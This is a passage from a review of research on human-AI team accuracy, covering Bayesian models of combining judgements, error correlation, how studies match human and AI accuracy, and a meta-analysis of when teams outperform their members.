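In *Who Should I Trust*, Shuai Ma and colleagues matched human and AI accuracy at guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Unaided people scored around 70% in a pilot, so the researchers selected cases on which their AI also scored 70%. In the main experiment, people working alone averaged 72.1%, and those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence averaged 72.0%.

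Three other groups used a system that estimated how likely the participant and the AI each were to be right on each case. One group saw both estimates. A second group had to answer before seeing the AI's advice whenever the system rated the participant higher, and for the third group the system withheld the AI's answer in those cases. The three groups' average accuracy ranged from 75.4% to 76.7%. The researchers attribute the size of this gain, 3 to 4%, partly to there being few cases that only one team member could get right.

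People working alone were right on about 80% of the cases that the AI got right. By this estimate, both were right on about 56% of all cases, only the AI on 14% and only the person on 16%. Teams could therefore gain up to about 14 points over people working alone. Overlapping errors had reduced this possible gain from the 19 to 20 points expected if errors were independent, but even the best group achieved only a third of the 14 points. The group that saw only the AI's confidence gained nothing, although the same 14 points were available to it.

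The way people chose therefore seems to have limited the gain at least as much as the shortage of suitable cases did. In a preliminary study with 30 people, the system's estimates identified the correct team member in 76% of the cases that only one member got right. Always following the estimates in the main experiment would have added about 7 points. A quarter of the participants who saw the estimates said they had ignored them.

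## How large a gap different kinds of errors can offset

A team can choose better between its members' answers if it knows how confident each member is. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how far apart a person and an AI can be in accuracy before combining their answers this way stops helping. The limit depends on how strongly the two members' confidence is correlated and on whether the team has to beat one person or two.

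In their study, an algorithm combined the answers, and no participant saw an AI's advice. The results therefore show how accurate a very good combination of independent answers can be, which may be more accurate than a person who gets advice from an AI.

### Confidence as a noisy signal

The task is to choose the right label for an image from a fixed list. In the model, the person and the AI each score every label, and each score is part signal and part noise. If the image shows a bear, the score for "bear" tends to be higher than the others, but noise can raise the score for "dog" above it.

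The person and the AI share some of the noise. A blur that makes a bear look like a dog to a person may do the same to an AI. The model represents this with a correlation, ρ, between the person's scores and the AI's. ρ is related to error overlap, but it also reflects how strongly each member leans towards every label, not only which final answers are wrong.

An AI can report its scores for all the labels, but a person gives only one label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The algorithm treats the person's scores as hidden and infers what it can about them. It uses images with known correct labels to learn how good each team member is and how correlated the members are. It then works out the most probable label for each new image.

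Let h be the strength of the person's signal, meaning how far the right label's score stands above the others on average, divided by the size of the noise. Let m be the same for the AI. If the noise is equally large for both, the strength of the combined signal, r, is given by:

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good people, m equals h, and the formula simplifies to r² = 2h² / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two people. The second person adds less as ρ increases.

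The pair's accuracy is the chance that the right label's combined score beats all the others. With L possible labels, this is:

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area below x. For each value x that the right label's score could have, the formula multiplies the likelihood of that value by the chance that all L − 1 wrong labels score lower. With two labels, accuracy is Φ(r/√2), so 80% accuracy corresponds to an r of about 1.19. Accuracy always rises with the strength of the combined signal, so comparing two pairs only requires comparing their values of r.

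### People and networks on the same blurred images

Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 participants labelled 200 images, for a total of 28,997 classifications. At least six people labelled each image.

The AI systems were five image-recognition networks: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. The researchers prepared four versions of each, ranging from one with no training on distorted images to one trained on them in ten passes. Accuracy varied widely across the versions, and some did better than people on the most distorted images.

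People and networks often found different images hard. On some images, all six people were unsure and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On others, all six people were right and confident, while at most one network was right. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

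Confidence scores contributed a good deal to the accuracy of the mixed pairs (one person and one network). On the most distorted images, these pairs averaged 74.8% when the algorithm used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes on each kind of object, and 63.6% when it used none of this information. The network's confidence mattered most. Leaving out only the network's confidence lowered the average to 70.1%, while leaving out only the person's lowered it to 73.8%.

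### The band in which a mixed pair wins

The researchers then made 320 comparisons, covering every combination of four noise levels, four amounts of practice and 20 ordered pairs of networks. In each, they tested whether a mixed pair was more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. It was only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. AlexNet, for instance, was sometimes so inaccurate that a person gained more from a second person than from the network.

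The formula predicts a similar band. Steyvers and colleagues drew the predicted band using correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. If the person is the stronger member and h is set to 1, two people have a combined r² of 2/1.62, or about 1.235. The mixed pair's r² is (1 + m² − 0.66m)/0.891, which is larger only if m is above 0.79, so the network's signal must be at least about 79% as strong as the person's. If the network is stronger, the mixed pair is compared with two networks, and the person's signal must be at least about 72% as strong as the network's for the mixed pair to do better.

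If people and networks were uncorrelated, these minimums would fall to about 48% and 41%. Errors that are more independent can therefore offset a much larger gap, though not an unlimited one.

The table shows how accurate an AI must be, according to the formula, for a mixed pair to beat both other pairs when the person is 80% accurate. Accuracy is not proportional to signal strength, so an AI whose signal is 79% as strong is not 79% as accurate.

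| Number of possible answers | Person–AI correlation of 0.33 | No person–AI correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 75% to 88% | 66% to 98% |
| Sixteen | 63% to 96% | 35% to almost 100% |

With 16 possible answers, the band is 33 points wide for this person, though Steyvers and colleagues call it relatively narrow. With two answers it is only 13 points wide, partly because guessing gets 50% right. Many of the experiments described so far, including those on reviews, income and reoffending, had two possible answers. On such tasks, a gap of 10 points can put a mixed pair outside the band.

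### Beating two people or beating one

Requiring a human-AI pair to beat a pair of people is a stricter test than complementarity as defined here, which requires a team to beat only the person alone and the AI alone. Two people are normally more accurate than one when an algorithm combines their answers. In the two-answer example, adding a second person whose correlation with the first is 0.62 raises accuracy from 80% to 82.5%, so the human-AI pair has to beat 82.5%.

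The stricter test suits a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second radiologist or an AI. If the hospital already has one radiologist and one AI and wants to know whether to use both, the right comparison is between the team and each member alone.

On that easier test, the limit on the gap almost disappears. The formula for the combined signal can also be written as:

r² = h² + (m − ρh)² / (1 − ρ²)

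The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only when the ratio of the two signal strengths, m/h, equals their correlation, ρ. Otherwise the pair is more accurate than the person alone, however large the gap. When the AI is stronger, the same is true with h and m swapped. An ideal combination can therefore achieve complementarity without matched accuracy, although some tests require it.

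The gain can be very small, however. The next table again assumes an 80% accurate person, two possible answers and a correlation of 0.33.

| AI alone | Mixed pair | Gain over the person alone | Better than two people (82.5%)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 84.9% | 4.9 points | Yes |
| 75% | 82.7% | 2.7 points | Barely |
| 70% | 81.1% | 1.1 points | No |
| 65% | 80.2% | 0.2 points | No |
| 61% | 80.0% | None | No |

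A gain of 0.2 points is less than half the standard error of the average score in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, so a study of that size would have almost no chance of detecting it. Bansal and colleagues expected this when they chose to match human and AI accuracy.

The 61% accurate AI is still right on some cases that the person gets wrong, so there is room for improvement, but the confidence scores do not help identify those cases. An even weaker AI would be slightly useful again, because its signal would be mostly noise that the person shares, and an ideal combiner could subtract that noise from the person's signal. This would require treating the AI's support for an answer as evidence against it, which someone taking advice is unlikely to do.

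A less accurate person can be the better partner for an AI if their signals are less correlated with the AI's. Suppose an AI is 80% accurate on two-answer questions and could work with either of two people. The first is also 80% accurate, but their signals have a correlation of 0.7 with the AI's, and together they reach about 82%. The second is only 75% accurate, but their signals are uncorrelated with the AI's, and that pair reaches about 86%. The second person's accuracy could fall to 64%, 16 points below the first person's, before the first became the better partner.

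### How later work used the result

Researchers have sometimes applied the band to the easier test of beating a single member. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define complementarity as beating a human or an AI working alone, then cite the 2022 paper as showing that complementarity is possible only within a limited range of accuracy differences. That limit comes from the comparison with same-kind pairs, and the formula implies no such limit when the comparison is with single members.

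In their own analysis, they found another way to offset a gap. An AI whose confidence reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones can be a better partner than a more accurate AI whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. They found this in the 2022 image data as well as in theory. Reliable confidence helped most when the person was fairly accurate. A team with a weak person follows the AI most of the time, so the AI's accuracy matters more.

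Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether a weaker person can improve a team of AI systems. They combined the members' answers using a logistic regression that weights each answer by the member's confidence. On the most distorted images, where most of the networks outperformed people, adding a person improved on each network alone and on every pair of networks.

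They found the same on a harder task, in which 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models tried to tell real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but every model and combination of models did better with an expert added. The benefit of adding an expert was no longer reliable when the algorithm ignored confidence. On the images, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams that included a person, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that it mattered with their own algorithm.

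These results support the formula's prediction that a weaker member can still help, but they don't cover very large gaps in accuracy. Yáñez and colleagues chose abstracts on which the experts' accuracy was closer to the models', and left out the strongest models, because they expected a far better teammate to make complementarity harder to achieve.

### What an ideal combiner has to know

The algorithm can benefit from a much weaker member because it has a measure of how good each member is, which two people discussing a decision often lack. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which pairs of people judged which of two brief displays contained a pattern with higher contrast. When they disagreed, they had to settle on a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their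 better member, but pairs with very different eyesight did not.

Bahrami and colleagues explain this by proposing that people tell each other how confident they are, but confidence reflects both how clear something looked and how reliable the viewer's eyes are. A pair that just adds up its members' confidence gives a poor judge too much weight. By their formula, the pair does worse than its better member when the weaker one is less than about 41% as sensitive. On two-answer questions of a fixed difficulty, someone who is 80% accurate would do better alone than with a partner who is less than about 64% accurate.

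Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, found the same pattern in pairs who couldn't talk and instead moved linked handles towards an answer. Pairs with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 did better than their better member, and pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse. In both studies the gap mattered because of how the pairs combined what they knew.

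Adding up the evidence would work well if members' errors were independent and each member's confidence matched their real chance of being right. When errors may be correlated, accurate confidence isn't enough. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg consider yes-or-no decisions in which every member reports a probability that is accurate on average. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member. Combining judgements well therefore also requires knowing how they are related. People can get this wrong, and Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call one such mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026).

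Guo and colleagues propose a simple limit on error correlation above which no combination of answers and confidence can help. However, their accompanying formula gives a joint accuracy of 95.75% for two members who are each 75% accurate and err independently. The highest possible accuracy is 93.75%, reached by choosing the correct answer whenever at least one member gives it.

### Where different errors come from

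*Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) bases a theory of management decisions on information that only the person has, which is one of the sources of different errors that Hemmer and colleagues identified. In hiring, a manager and an AI can both use a candidate's CV, but perhaps only the manager knows what the candidate said in an interview and how they behaved.

They propose that a mixed group is likely to beat both an all-human group and an all-AI group if the AI has enough data, and people have enough private information, for each to do better than chance. The person and the AI need not be equally accurate, and neither needs to be good enough to use alone. If people had no private information, a sufficiently powerful AI could in principle match anything they could do with the shared data, although finding and training such an AI may be impractical.

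Choudhary and colleagues compare mixed groups with same-kind groups, as Steyvers and colleagues do, but require much less accuracy. Doing better than chance isn't enough in Steyvers and colleagues' model. In the two-answer example, a mixed pair can't beat two 80% accurate people unless the AI is at least 66% accurate, even if the person and the AI are uncorrelated. Choudhary and colleagues say their conditions make a gain likely but don't guarantee it. They illustrate this with two people who estimate the length of a 5-metre pole. If one says 5 metres and the other says 6, the average is 5.5, which is worse than the first estimate alone.

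Because errors need to be independent, they advise that people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that a third person combine the two. They also point out that a firm replacing one of two people with an AI should not automatically keep the more accurate person, because the other person's errors may differ more from the AI's.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Steyvers and colleagues could measure each network's accuracy because they had the correct labels. Someone who uses an AI for a new kind of problem may not have such labels. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be certain of benefiting from the AI. They call this benefit complementarity, but they measure it only against the person working alone, so it is augmentation.

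In their model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the effect of an experiment. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and can see how the AI's estimates compare with their own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. If they knew this, any information the AI added to their own would help, much as in the formula for the combined signal.

Without that knowledge, the person can still guarantee an improvement by adjusting their own estimate slightly in the direction of whatever is new in the AI's. This works if the AI's estimates follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's.

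If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when:

shared error < minimum usefulness of the AI × noise share of the person's estimates

Shared error is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. The AI's minimum usefulness is the smallest possible covariance between its estimates and the truth. The noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If it is a fifth, the shared error must be less than a fifth of the AI's minimum usefulness. This limit is lower for a more accurate person, so the guarantee is easiest to obtain when the person is weak and the AI is strong. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards letting the AI replace the person.

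Their data suggest that human and AI errors are often positively correlated. They compared people's forecasts with those of language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The correlation was 0.96 on 7,383 forecasts from a benchmark of real-world questions, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The researchers tried several prompts to make the models' errors differ more from people's, such as asking for contrarian reasoning, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

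In that one case, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, the correlation fell to −0.34 and the AI became less accurate, with its average squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining its predictions with people's gave 6.5% less error than people's statistically recalibrated predictions alone, compared with 2.7% less when the AI had its ordinary prompt. People were far more accurate than the AI on this task, so the combination beat both, and its advantage over people grew even though the accuracy gap had widened.

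## Ways of matching accuracy and the errors they introduce

Researchers can make a person and an AI equally accurate by changing the cases, the AI, the working conditions or the people. Each of these methods also changes other things that affect the team's accuracy, such as how often the person and the AI get the same cases wrong, or how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes.

### Selecting cases

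Suppose an AI gets 95% of reviews right, and researchers want it to score 84%, about as well as people do. Like Bansal and colleagues, they pick 50 reviews, of which the AI gets 42 right and 8 wrong. A random 50 would contain only two or three errors, so participants see errors about three times as often as they would in ordinary use.

The AI answers each review as before, but the new mix of reviews changes both its score and people's scores. Suppose that people working alone are right on 85% of the reviews the AI gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong, and that the AI's advice changes these figures to 95% and 60%.

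| | All reviews | The chosen 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 95% | 84% |
| Person alone | 84% | 82% |
| Team | 93% | 89% |

The team beats the AI by 5 points on the chosen reviews and trails it by 2 points on reviews in general, even though people handle each kind of review the same way in both sets. In practice, people might behave differently, since they have more reason to check an AI that fails on one case in six than one that fails on one in twenty. The person's score also drops slightly on the chosen reviews, because the reviews the AI gets wrong are harder for people too. Accuracies that matched in an earlier pilot can therefore differ once researchers have picked their cases.

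Picking extra errors also makes the AI's confidence misleading. Suppose the AI is normally right on 80% of the reviews where it reports 80% confidence. If researchers draw the extra errors without regard to confidence, the AI will be right on little more than half of such reviews in the chosen set. Selecting reviews may also change the kinds of error. Keeping only unambiguous reviews, as Bansal and colleagues did, removes mistakes on borderline cases, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones a careful reader could spot.

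Zhang and colleagues avoided the confidence problem by selecting cases by the AI's confidence instead of by whether it was right. This kept its confidence a good guide to its accuracy. They divided the confidence range, from 50% to 100%, into five equal bands and drew eight cases at random from each. Because the AI's confidence matched its real accuracy well, its expected score was roughly the average of the bands' midpoints, or 75%, and it did score 75%. However, this method increased the share of difficult cases, which were difficult for people too.

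### Choosing or weakening a model

Researchers can instead keep an ordinary mix of cases and use a less accurate AI. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, trained their networks to different degrees on distorted images. The mistakes are then those of a real model, in their natural proportions. But besides making more errors, a weaker model may fail on different cases than a stronger one, and its confidence may be a better or worse guide to when it fails.

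Removing information from a model may barely reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of their income model without marital status, the most important attribute, and its accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other attributes carried much of the same information. The researchers wanted to see whether people would rely on the model less if they knew they had a fact it lacked. People didn't, and their final answers were no more accurate overall.

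### Simulating an AI

Researchers can set an AI's accuracy exactly if they simulate the AI by writing its answers themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found simulated AI systems in 7 of the 22 studies it reviewed, and 5 of the 7 clinical comparisons that Campagner and colleagues collected used a simulated system.

The researchers also decide, deliberately or not, how much the AI's errors overlap with people's. Errors placed at random will be roughly independent of people's errors. For a person and an AI who are both 75% accurate, that leaves about 19 points of room for gain. In Campagner and colleagues' study of colorectal lesions, which used a real AI, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.36 between the clinicians' errors and the AI's. That correlation would leave the same pair only 12 points of room. Random errors can also fall on cases that no real model would get wrong,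 which makes them easier to catch.

Some researchers script more realistic failures. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), the AI was set to be right 60% of the time and to fail only in specific weather conditions, because real systems tend to fail on unfamiliar or degraded data. The researchers wanted to see whether people would notice the pattern. Those who did could rely on the AI selectively much more easily than if the same number of errors had been random.

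*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) simulated an AI that did badly on two known groups of cases. Each participant labelled 30 reviews or images. The AI made one error on the 20 ordinary cases and seven on the 10 cases from those groups, so its accuracy was 73%, but participants had been told it was 90%. According to the paper, an experiment with a true accuracy of 90% would have been too long. At the same error rates, it would have needed 120 ordinary cases instead of 20.

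They argued that the discrepancy shouldn't affect comparisons between kinds of advice, because everyone who saw the AI faced the same one. That is reasonable, but the discrepancy does affect comparisons with the AI alone. On bird photographs, people who had descriptions of the AI's weak spots beat both unaided people and the AI, but the AI in that comparison was the 73% version.

A simulated AI's accuracy can also depend on the mix of cases. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood vessels in mouse brains are flowing or stalled. The researchers created three versions of an AI, each 75% accurate when half the vessels were stalled. In the real game, players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one, and at that ratio the three versions would differ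 in accuracy.

| Version of the AI | Right on flowing vessels | Right on stalled vessels | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy at the game's mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Few false alarms | 95% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| Few missed stalls | 55% | 95% | 75% | 63% |

### Making the task harder or easier for one side

Noise, time limits and missing information can all lower accuracy. Adding noise to an image doesn't change what it depicts, but it usually makes the task harder for both the person and the AI, as it did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. How much the noise narrows the gap in accuracy between them depends on which of them handles it better.

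A time limit affects only the person, but it can change how people use the AI's advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing the AI's answer before people gave their own, showing it afterwards, and mixing the two. Without time pressure, accuracy was similar in all three conditions. Under time pressure, the mixed condition was less accurate than the others. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster than those who saw it afterwards, but accepted more wrong advice. A researcher who used a time limit to lower people's accuracy to the AI's might therefore also make them choose less carefully between their own answer and the AI's.

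Helping people match the AI's accuracy can also make their errors more like the AI's. Zhang and colleagues showed participants income statistics from the same data they had used to train the AI, and later suggested this as one reason the participants and the AI made similar errors. The statistics may have narrowed the accuracy gap but also reduced how much the team could gain from working together. Withholding information from the AI alone reduces the overlap, because the person can contribute information the AI lacks.

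### Choosing people by skill

Researchers can also keep the AI and the cases the same and look at people whose accuracy is close to the AI's. Inkpen and colleagues did this after the fact by sorting 58 Stall Catchers players by their scores on 40 videos without the AI's help.

| Group | Players | Alone | With the 75% accurate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
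| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The middle group was the closest to the AI in accuracy, though still 7 points below it, and its members' results varied the most. Twenty of them improved with the AI's advice, 11 got worse and two stayed the same. Six of the eight who had the AI that missed few stalls ended up more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 12 who had the balanced version. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject many of that AI's false alarms and benefit from the stalls it found. The groups were small and the difference between the three versions was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that even for people of similar skill, the result depends on which errors the AI makes, not only on how accurate it is.

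Sorting people by a single score also introduces errors. For someone whose real accuracy is 68%, a score on 40 videos has a standard error of about 7 points, so some players were probably put in the wrong group. The high performers averaged 83% in an earlier practice round without the AI, so some of their 88% may have been luck. If so, the AI's advice may have helped them by a few points even though their score didn't change. But the practice round had only 20 videos and came first, so it may equally have understated their skill.

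### A match to the average person

Most studies match the AI to people's average score, which can leave its accuracy far from that of most individuals. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, unaided people averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the AI scored 84%. If people's scores followed a bell curve, only about a quarter of them were within 3 points of the AI. Some of the spread is luck, since each person judged only 50 reviews, but allowing for that raises the share only to about three in ten.

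These differences also affect the standard the team has to beat. By the same estimate, about four in ten people were really more accurate than the AI. If those people had worked alone and everyone else had copied the AI, average accuracy would have been about 86%. The team's 89% is 5 points better than the AI alone, but only about 3 points better than this ideal division of the work.

### Small sets of cases

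The AI answered 13 of Bansal and colleagues' 20 law-school questions correctly, or 65%. That score is exact for those questions but only a rough estimate of the AI's accuracy on similar ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 350 questions.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* used images of three skin cancers and 12 benign moles. The AI got 12 of the 15 right, which gives an interval of about 55% to 93% for its accuracy. The paper also reports that the AI was 83% accurate on a much larger validation set, so the 15 cases were fairly typical for the AI, but readers can't tell whether they were typical for people, whose accuracy ranged from 6% on one case to 90% on another. Replacing two or three cases could have changed the accuracy gap considerably.

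The difference in accuracy between one person and an AI is also hard to measure. If they are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 30% of cases, the difference measured over 50 cases has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. A person and an AI who appear matched could easily differ in true accuracy by 10 points.

Pooling studies doesn't remove this uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in their meta-analysis estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images and others from as many as 500. They weighted the results by how much each varied between participants, which doesn't account for the number of images.

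### Comparing the team with the higher of two noisy scores

If both standalone scores are estimates, the higher one, which the team has to beat, is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose a person and an AI are both really 80% accurate, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The higher score will average 81.1%. A team that is really 81% accurate would then appear, on average, slightly worse than its higher-scoring member.

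The inflation is largest, about 0.56 standard errors, when the two true accuracies are equal. It falls to 0.2 standard errors when the true gap is one standard error, and to 0.05 when the gap is two, because chance then seldom changes which member scores higher. Matching accuracy makes a real gain easier to achieve, but it also makes the benchmark most likely to be too high.

The inflation is smaller if the person and the AI work on the same cases, since an easy set raises both scores. It is also smaller if only one score is uncertain. In the beer-review study, about 100 people worked alone and the AI's score on the chosen reviews was exact, so the inflation was probably less than half a point. Inflation matters more in small experiments, or where the expected gain is only a point or two. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of cases to decide which member is better and another to compare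 that member with the team.

Researchers can also introduce the opposite error by testing several kinds of AI assistance and reporting the best. If five kinds are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average, which is about twice the largest inflation of the benchmark.

### What a careful study reports

A careful study gives the accuracy gap with a confidence interval that reflects both the number of cases and the number of people. It also describes how the researchers chose the cases and how accurate the AI was before that selection. If it reports the team's accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and wrong, readers can estimate the team's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases. Ferrario and colleagues formally define complementarity relative to a particular dataset, so their measure depends on the cases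 used.

The study should also report error overlap, preferably as counts of the cases that both members, only one of them, or neither got right. Campagner and colleagues publish such counts, which show that error overlap can differ widely even when accuracy gaps are similar. The AI was about 4 points more accurate than the radiologists reading knee scans, and about 3 points more accurate than the clinicians looking for inflammation in small-bowel videos. But the correlation between human and AI errors was about 0.04 for the knee scans, which left 14 points of room for gain, and about 0.37 for the videos, which left 9.

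Another useful measure is how much information the AI's answers add to people's own judgements. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculated this for four tasks from an earlier dataset and found that it predicted how much the AI's advice reduced people's errors. The measure predicts augmentation, so a study using it would still have to compare the team with the AI alone.

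Finally, testing teams at several gaps between human and AI accuracy can show whether a gain depends on the match, which an experiment at a single matched accuracy cannot. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) used several tasks, included cases unlike those in the AI's training data, and compared each team with the AI on the same cases. The AI did better than the teams on familiar kinds of case, but its lead was generally smaller on unfamiliar ones.

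## What the meta-analyses found

Few experiments test the same kind of team at several gaps between human and AI accuracy, but the gap varies widely between experiments. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can therefore compare experiments in which the AI was more accurate with those in which the person was. The main one is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the version of their review published in Nature Human Behaviour.

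The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that gave enough information about the person alone, the AI alone and the team. These papers described 106 experiments. Many tried several kinds of AI assistance or measured performance in several ways, so they could calculate 370 results. About nine in ten results came from decision tasks, in which people chose between options or estimated a number.

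### One scale for different experiments

Some experiments measured accuracy, others the size of people's errors or the quality of their work. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores as a multiple of how much individual scores vary:

g = small-sample correction × (team's average − comparison average) / pooled standard deviation

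The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of scores in the two groups. The correction lowers g by about 6% for two groups of seven people and by less than half a percent for two groups of 100. A positive g means the team did better than whatever the researchers compared it with. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, people working alone averaged 82% (standard deviation 9 points), and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89% (standard deviation 5 points). The pooled standard deviation is about 7 points, so the 7-point gain gives a g of nearly 1. If individual scores had varied twice as much, the same gain would have given a g of about 0.5.

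Scores also vary more when each person judges only a few cases, because luck plays a larger part. If everyone's true accuracy were 80%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points over 15 cases, but only 2 points over 500. The same real gain therefore tends to give a larger g in a longer experiment, and readers need the standard deviation to convert g back into percentage points.

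Experiments often compare several kinds of AI assistance with the same group of unaided people, so results from the same experiment are not independent. Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistical model that groups results by experiment, so that an experiment that tried a dozen kinds of assistance would not count as a dozen experiments.

### The average team

| Team compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
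| --- | --- | --- |
| The better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The weaker member | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, teams showed augmentation but not complementarity. The average team scored between its two members, much closer to the better one. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, teams would have scored about 2 points below the better member and 6 points above the person alone.

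MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), says that teams did not surpass AI systems working on their own. But the estimated difference between teams and AI alone is positive, though its confidence interval just includes zero. Teams did clearly worse than whichever member was better in each experiment, which was the person in about a third of the results.

No single study accounts for the loss. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each result, experiment or paper in turn, the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They also checked for publication bias. If small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, published small studies will report larger effects than big ones. The researchers found this pattern in the comparisons with the person alone, so 0.64 may be too high. They didn't find it in the comparisons with the better member, perhaps because many researchers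 and journals care mainly about whether an AI helps people.

### Who was stronger

The average loss of 0.23 combines two very different groups of results.

| Stronger alone | Results | Team vs person | Team vs AI | Team vs better member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |

Teams did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (confidence interval −0.71 to −0.37) and better than the person when the person was stronger (0.28 to 0.65). Both effects are medium-sized. The difference between these two groups was clearer than the differences by task, type of data or year.

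When the person is stronger than the AI, the person is the better member, so the 0.40 and 0.46 in the table describe the same comparisons. They differ because the statistical model assumed that results vary equally whether the AI or the person is stronger. When the researchers analysed the two cases separately, they got −0.53 for a stronger AI and 0.39 for a stronger person. Results varied more with a stronger AI, so the gain with a stronger person is probably nearer 0.4 than 0.46.

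The researchers also plotted the 315 accuracy results from decision tasks. In 140 of these (44.4%), the team beat both the person and the AI. In another 25, it beat the AI but not the person, and in the remaining 150 it scored below the AI. These counts include differences regardless of statistical significance and give more weight to experiments with many conditions. Still, they show that complementarity was fairly common even though the average was negative.

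### How widely the results varied

Sampling error, or chance in who took part, accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in how teams compared with their better member. About three quarters of the variation was between experiments, and nearly all the rest was between results from the same experiment.

If true effects follow a bell curve, Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates of this variation imply that 95% of them are between about −2.4 and 1.9. The true effect in a new experiment could therefore be a very large loss or a very large gain.

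Knowing whether the person or the AI was stronger doesn't narrow the range of results much. Results where the AI was stronger varied about as much as the full set. By the same bell-curve estimate, when the AI was stronger, the team would truly beat it in about a third of cases. When the person was stronger, the team would truly do worse than the person in about three in ten cases.

In two experiments that divided the work in advance, teams beat an AI that was more accurate than the people. In a 2021 experiment by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists told an AI which features of each patient to consider, and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%. In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which it was more confident in itself than in the person, and left the rest to the person.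 People alone scored 67%, the AI 75%, and the team 84%. Both teams achieved complementarity despite gaps of 12 and 8 points between the people and the AI, but neither used the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

Dividing the work didn't always help. In a third experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries got an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had only four results on divided work, and the average g, 0.22, was not statistically significant.

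### Task type, data and year

Besides whether the human or the AI was stronger, Vaccaro and colleagues found several other moderators, which are study features associated with better or worse results. These included task type, data type and publication year. Creation tasks, in which people produced open-ended work such as text or images, had an average g of 0.19 against the better member. That estimate was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the −0.27 for decision tasks.

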